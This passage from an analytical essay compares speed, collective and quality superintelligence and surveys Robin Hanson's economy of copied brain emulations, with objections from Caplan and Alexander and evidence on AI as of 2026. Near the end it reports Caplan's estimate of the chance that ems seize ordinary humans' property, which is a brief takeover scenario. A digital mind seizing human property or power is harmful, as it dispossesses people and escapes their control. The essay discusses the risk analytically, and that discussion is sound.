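Grace went further and argued that a sufficiently fast single mind could at least match a comparable collective, since it would not need to divide the work or communicate. Someone who thinks ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one. In practice, though, speed is not always an option, because Amdahl's law limits how much faster extra processors can make one mind. The same processors can still run more copies of it.

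Most of the ten advantages fit one of the three forms better than the others, though Bostrom does not match them up himself. Faster components and signals mainly produce speed superintelligence. Duplicability, goal coordination and memory sharing produce collective superintelligence, and larger memories, editability and new modules improve quality. More hardware could go into one bigger mind or into more copies, and reliability helps all three forms.

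Hinton's argument is therefore mostly for a collective superintelligence, but an unusually integrated one. Bostrom thought that if the inhabitants of MegaEarth became integrated enough, they might turn into a single mind and gain in quality too. Copies that constantly share everything they learn would be partway there. They would also lose some of the variety that makes groups useful, because identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Training the copies in different fields would restore some variety but make their memories harder to merge.

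### From faster hardware to better minds

Processors run ten million times as fast as neurons, but a digital mind's speed advantage over a person could be much smaller, because each processor has to do the work of many synapses. Bostrom concedes that in 2014 the brain's computing power still compared well with that of computers, although the best supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates for the brain. The fastest, China's Tianhe-2, performed 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Yudkowsky used a rough estimate of at most 2 × 10¹⁶ for a brain. Even with perfect programming, Tianhe-2 could have run one mind of that size at only about 1.7 times human speed, using 17.6 megawatts where a brain uses about 20 watts. Supercomputers have since passed 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would raise the speedup to 50 times or more.

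Bostrom's million-fold speedup is a claim about what physics allows. Light travels more than a million times as fast as nerve signals, and a synapse gives off more than a million times as much heat as thermodynamics requires. Much faster minds are therefore physically possible, but these facts don't show that anyone will soon build one.

Faster thinking may also achieve less than the speedup suggests. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Grace reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that slower processes would soon limit progress. Members of the reading group gave the examples of a drug developer, who has to follow patients for years to learn a treatment's long-term effects, and an astronomer studying an event that happens once a decade, who has to wait for the next one. Another member pointed out that making everyone ten times as fast is like making physics ten times as slow. Crops and factories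 would seem much slower, but email would still seem almost instant. Kelly's objection is strong for medicine and farming but much weaker for mathematics or programming, where most of the work can happen inside a computer.

Bengio was among the doubters. Brundage quotes him as saying in 2015 that AI research might one day face "a kind of wall" because the complexity of problems grows exponentially, and that human intelligence might face it too. If the work doubles with each element added to a problem, a million times as much computing power allows only 20 more elements, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Bengio thought such a wall could also explain why whales are not superintelligent despite their large brains. He said we might then get computers as smart as humans with quick access to far more knowledge, which he called "very different from the super-intelligence notion".

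By 2023 Bengio was himself arguing that digital minds have advantages. The ones he cited could make a machine much more capable than any person even if no mind can get far with the hardest problems.

### Whether more minds produce more results

MegaEarth is persuasive only if more scientists produce more science, which Phil Goetz, a member of the reading group, disputed in *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*. Using four lists of significant advances, Goetz found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientific journals grew by a similar factor, and Goetz guessed that the number of scientists did too. If so, the total number of significant advances hardly changed. Goetz blamed a shortage of attention, arguing that researchers can read only so many papers and mostly choose ones that others already cite, so the field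 never absorbs most of the extra work.

Other members replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first important experiments needed a sample and a few wires. Some years later, a publishable experiment needed a clean stack of graphene and boron nitride layers with wires in exact positions. This member added that each major discovery now depends on many more layers of smaller ones, which such lists leave out. He or she also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in 1700. Another member admitted that the evidence fits several explanations about equally well.

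The explanations have different consequences for digital minds. If the problem is attention, memory sharing could largely solve it, because copies would learn what one of them discovered without having to find and read a paper. If the easy discoveries are running out, copies would face the same harder problems as people, and each additional copy would contribute less than the one before, so a million copies would get further than a thousand, but not a thousand times as far.

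There is now some direct evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. The agents' combined search time was about 20,000 hours, or ten working years for one person. Each agent can search separately and biologists can check each find, so this is the kind of task at which Bostrom expected collectives to excel.

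The agents' share of the credit for the discovery is disputed. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reported for CNN that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the case shows that many copies can do a lot of work quickly, but it is weaker evidence that they can decide what is worth looking for.

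In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Adding more copies of the AI would not remove that need. By contrast, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites an interview published on November 29 with the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. He said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

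Kavukcuoglu may have been describing a change since October, but both statements could also be true of the same period. If each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate.

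## Hanson's economy of copied brain emulations, 1994 to 2016

Yudkowsky and Bostrom compared the abilities of digital and human minds. Hanson asked what would happen to wages and economic growth if digital minds were no cleverer than people but cheap to copy.

### Copying a mind without understanding it

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that designing a human-level mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt, an impression he had formed in nine years of AI research. If so, computers could match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them to think. But programmers can port a program to a new kind of machine without knowing how the program works, as long as they understand its programming language.

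Hanson thought a brain might be portable in the same way. Neuroscientists would need a good model of how each small unit, such as a cell or synapse, responds to its neighbors. They would also need a scan of one person's brain that recorded every unit's state and connections. Combining the scan with good enough models would produce a working emulation, though nobody could explain its thinking. A copy would need no childhood or schooling, so the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them and somebody would pay for it.

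Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no feelings either way about having copies. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and she thinks a copy's life would be worth living on $15,000, including the cost of its hardware. A lender can pay for the hardware, and the copy can repay the loan and still have more than $15,000. She therefore agrees to be copied, and keeps agreeing for the same reason until competition among lawyers has pushed the wage down to about $15,000. Lawyers who won't work for that leave the trade. There are now more contract lawyers than before, and a large share of them are copies of her.

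Only a few uploads need to think as she does, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. If one equally good lawyer would accept $12,000, copies of that lawyer take over instead. Hanson concluded that human values would start to evolve again, favoring people who find life worth living even when it is hard or short.

Hanson did not think everyone else had to lose. Total wealth would rise, and people who owned shares in the firms lending to uploads could stop working and still get richer. People who owned little besides their ability to earn wages would lose, and he advised readers to diversify.

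### What speed costs

Hanson (2016) worked out the scenario at book length in *The Age of Em*, which he revised in 2018. He assumes that ems are cheap, that people can copy them and run them at different speeds, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He also assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so people can improve ems only through a limited set of small changes, or "tweaks". This rules out most of the editability that Yudkowsky and Bostrom emphasized.

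The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. This probably holds from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Brain cells work in parallel, so engineers can speed up an em by dividing its cells among more processors. They can also run many slow ems in turn on one processor. The upper limit is plausible for ordinary chips. At a million times human speed, the 5 milliseconds between a neuron's firings become 5 nanoseconds, or ten cycles of a two-gigahertz processor. With so few cycles for each neural step, adding processors can't help much.

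The need to store an em's memories limits how much money can be saved by running it slowly. An em at half speed needs half as much computation but just as much storage. If computing at human speed costs $100 a year and storage costs one cent, the total is 11 cents at a thousandth of human speed and 2 cents at a ten-thousandth. Halving the speed again saves only half a cent, and the total never falls below one cent. The slowest speed worth running is therefore about where storage and computation cost the same. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports Hanson's estimates of this speed, which range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed, with a middle value of one ten-billionth. An em that had run at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

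Such speeds would suit retired ems, who could live on very small savings. Fast ems would have trouble talking over long distances. People react in about 0.1 seconds, and a conversation feels natural if the signal's round trip takes no longer than that. For ems running at 1,000 times human speed, the limit is 0.1 milliseconds, so even with signals traveling at the speed of light, they could be at most 15 kilometers apart for a conversation to feel natural.

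| Speed | Reaction time | Farthest partner for natural conversation | Subjective time in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km | 1 month |
| 1,000× | 0.1 milliseconds | 15 km | 83 years |
| 1,000,000× | 0.1 microseconds | 15 m | 83,000 years |

Hanson expects most ems to run at about 1,000 times human speed, partly because at that speed they can meet anyone in a large city through virtual reality. Another reason is that he expects the economy to double about once a month, so slower ems' jobs would change before their careers were over (last column).

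### Wages, spurs and clans

In an interview before the book came out, Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a formula for the wage in each type of job:

wage = cost of hardware + (cost of training / number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job

If training one excellent lawyer costs $10 million and the lawyer then makes a million copies, training adds $10 to the cost of each. In the book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He expects this once ems of about 1,000 different people compete and about 1,000 useful tweaks are available.

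Ems inherit the human need for rest, which makes short-lived copies attractive. An em who works eight hours a day occupies hardware for 24 hours, whereas a copy made at the start of the workday and ended after eight hours occupies it for only eight, so it costs a third as much. If ems work 12 hours a day, as Hanson thinks they might, the copy costs half as much. He calls these copies spurs and expects them to do most em work, often in tasks that take a subjective hour. When a spur ends, whatever it learned from its task is lost. Hanson thinks that ems would regard this as forgetting a few hours rather than dying, and that those who felt otherwise would get less work.

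All the copies of one original person form a clan. Because employers can copy the best worker in a trade instead of hiring the second best, Hanson expects about 1,000 clans to earn most of the wages. Ems would trust their clans more than people trust their families. A clan could borrow money, negotiate with employers and use the experience of millions of similar lives to advise its members.

Hanson's clans still have trouble coordinating. In 1994 he wrote that some families of copies might be very loyal "while others might fight constantly." Two copies start with the same memories but soon have different jobs, friends and interests, and each new copy competes with the others for wages. In the book, clans try to keep their members from arguing or competing, and firms need strong rules against clan nepotism, which Hanson expects to be a worse problem than family nepotism is today. Bostrom's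 copy clans avoid much of this because he defines them as having a common goal.

Copying also gives ems new ways to build trust. For example, an em may want to justify a decision that rests on a secret. The em and a skeptic each put a spur, a temporary copy of themselves, into a sealed computer, where the spurs discuss the secret freely. The computer reports only whether the skeptic's spur agrees, yes or no, and the spurs are then ended, so the secret never gets out. Humans can't do this because they can't copy themselves.

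### Why faster minds add little to growth

Hanson lists among the myths about growth the idea that an economy of minds running at 1,000 times human speed would grow far faster simply because its workers think faster. If cost is proportional to speed, the hardware for one em at that speed could instead run 1,000 ems at human speed, and either choice yields about the same number of hours of work. Yudkowsky's speed explosion, by contrast, had relied mostly on faster thinking.

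Hanson expects growth to come mostly from making workers in factories. His 1994 essay uses a standard model in which output is a product of powers of labor and other capital. With typical values,

output = A × capital^(1/3) × labor^(2/3)

where A stands for technology. Doubling the machines alone multiplies output by 2^(1/3), a gain of only 26%, because each worker has more machines than he or she can use well. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Today a factory can make machines in months, but a new worker takes about twenty years. If factories could make workers too, the whole economy could grow as fast as factories can reproduce themselves.

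Hanson estimates how fast the em economy could grow by looking at existing machines. Some 3D printers can print half their own parts in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in 33 days. He also extrapolates from the jumps in growth that came with farming and then industry, which gives a doubling time of a week to a month. He settles on one month, which would make the economy 4,096 times as large after a year. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it.

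### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan called the growth forecast the "single craziest claim" in Hanson's book, in a list of ten objections published by Econlib in June 2016. He argued that zoning laws, shortages of natural resources and any task that ems did badly could each hold up the rest of the economy, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate. Hanson answered that a skeptic could have said the same before farming or industry, and that his book describes the world after people have overcome such obstacles. Caplan replied in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, published on Bet On It, that doubling every month would mean overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks.

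Caplan is more convincing than Hanson on the specific figure. A printer's copying time does not include the mines, power stations and building permits that a growing economy also needs, and a trend based on two earlier jumps is weak evidence for the size of a third. Hanson's explanation of why growth would speed up is stronger than his estimate of how much. Bottlenecks would also affect wages. If factories could not build hardware quickly, renting it would stay expensive, and human workers would keep their jobs for longer.

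Caplan's other main objection was that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, docile workaholics with little personal life, and motivate them with threats if necessary. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and that the most productive people today are not robot-like.

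Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged it 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted again and found real disagreement on 12 of 19 claims, or 63%. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's view that ems would be docile. If he is right, the book's account of how ems live would change far more than its account of wages, because docile ems would accept low pay even more readily.

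Caplan also doubted that ordinary humans would keep their property. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing it, the chance per calendar year would be about 40%. That figure assumes about 100 generations a year. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would live 1,000 subjective years in a calendar year, or about 40 generations of 25 years, which makes the chance 18%. That is still alarming. Hanson said he was offering only "a reasonable hope" that humans could live as the em world's retirees.

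### Alexander's objections

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review: Age of Em*, accepted much of the economics but doubted that ems would come before other human-level AI. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved toward human ability in twenty years, and they typically said 5% to 10%. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Alexander objected that Hanson had dismissed surveys in which hundreds of researchers generally expected human-level AI within 50 years, yet accepted a few enthusiasts' estimate of about a century for ems. He added that engineers had built aircraft without first copying birds, and that researchers were still struggling to simulate a worm.

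Alexander also questioned the assumption that ems would stay recognizably human. An employer could give ems the equivalent of a stimulant in only one part of the brain, or control their sense of reward. Researchers could test such changes on thousands of copies, as Sotala had suggested, and restore any that went wrong. This is a serious problem for Hanson, who assumed that people would understand the brain too poorly to make many useful edits.

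Hanson's reply, *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), treated the likelihood of the scenario as a side topic and said he had less expertise on it. On tweaking ems, he argued that human traits mostly exist because they are useful. He said that breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and friendships help people get things done at work. He added that Alexander himself, who had a demanding job and a prolific blog, was the kind of person employers would want to copy unchanged. That may be right for the first ems, but it gives less reason to expect that years of experiments on copies would find nothing better.

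### The forecast against AI and emulation in 2026

Hanson predicted that when ems arrived, other AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities. Ems have not arrived, so the forecast could still come true, but AI has advanced much further than brain emulation.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) believes about ten people with current AI could do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it with a staff of about 35. He treats working out what the council should do in future as a separate matter. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) told an audience of economists that AI has solved a series of major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem. This progress is much faster than the researchers Hanson consulted expected.

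Emulation has advanced from worms to flies. According to the notes for the Prosthetic Gods podcast episode *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*, the company Eon Systems has connected a simulation of a fruit fly's brain wiring to a virtual body to reproduce walking and grooming. An em would have to preserve a person's skills and memories, but all flies walk and groom, so these behaviors don't test whether a model preserves what a particular fly had learned. A human brain also has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to model the brain, ended in 2024. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* summarizes the conclusion of an analysis that emulation is decades behind human-level AI and too expensive to run in competition with purpose-built systems.

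Hanson could answer that "halfway" should be measured in income, and people still earn far more than AI systems do. Even by that measure, the forecast now looks very likely to fail, because AI's share of income would have to stay small for the decades that emulation will still take.

Hanson nevertheless became more confident that the book would usefully describe the future. He had put the chance at at least 5%, and later raised it to 80% in a post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that software currently has the advantage of running on fast-improving hardware, and that ems would run on the same hardware and win back many jobs that people had lost. He thinks the scenario would still be relevant if ems earned only 10% of world income. He also considers it very unlikely that one team will find an insight that makes a machine good at nearly everything.

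Several competing companies have built today's AI in many steps, much as Hanson expected. But the same general-purpose models now do economic analysis, mathematics and programming, which weakens his argument that the variety of mental work would leave plenty for ems. In an interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he discussed full human-level AI arriving in 60 to 90 years, much sooner than his earlier estimate of two to four centuries. He was still presenting the em scenario in 2026, in a talk for the Foresight Institute called *The Age of EM*.

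### Which conclusions apply to other AI

Hanson's argument about training costs applies to any mind that people can copy. Developers pay once to train a model and then run many copies, and competition pushes the price of a copy's work toward the cost of its hardware. Hanson noted in 1994 that sellers may keep prices above that level to recover the cost of training. Today's developers do not ask a model whether another copy's life would be worth living, so the contract lawyer's minimum wage has no obvious equivalent, and the price can fall to the cost of hardware.

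The effect on human wages is less certain. An em can do all the desk work its original could, so it replaces the whole worker. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not whole jobs. Someone whose AI does half the work may become more valuable at the other half. Hanson's wage result applies only once AI can do nearly all of a job, and his growth argument applies only once it can do nearly all jobs, including physical ones.

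AI agents that start from the same saved state, finish one task and keep nothing afterwards are much like spurs. Developers don't use them to save on sleep, though, because the model never needed any. Extra hardware also can't speed up a language model's token-by-token output as freely as Hanson expects for ems. Ems that have lived apart each need their own memory, but many copies of a model can share one stored set of weights, so storage doesn't set the same minimum cost for each copy.

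Hanson's predictions about clan loyalty, office politics and retirement depend on ems having human minds, so they are of little use for predicting AI that doesn't. One em can train and then be copied to make a million workers, but those workers cannot combine their experience in a single em. In 1994 Hanson mentioned merging copies only as something people might learn to do later, and he thought the upload era would then be over.
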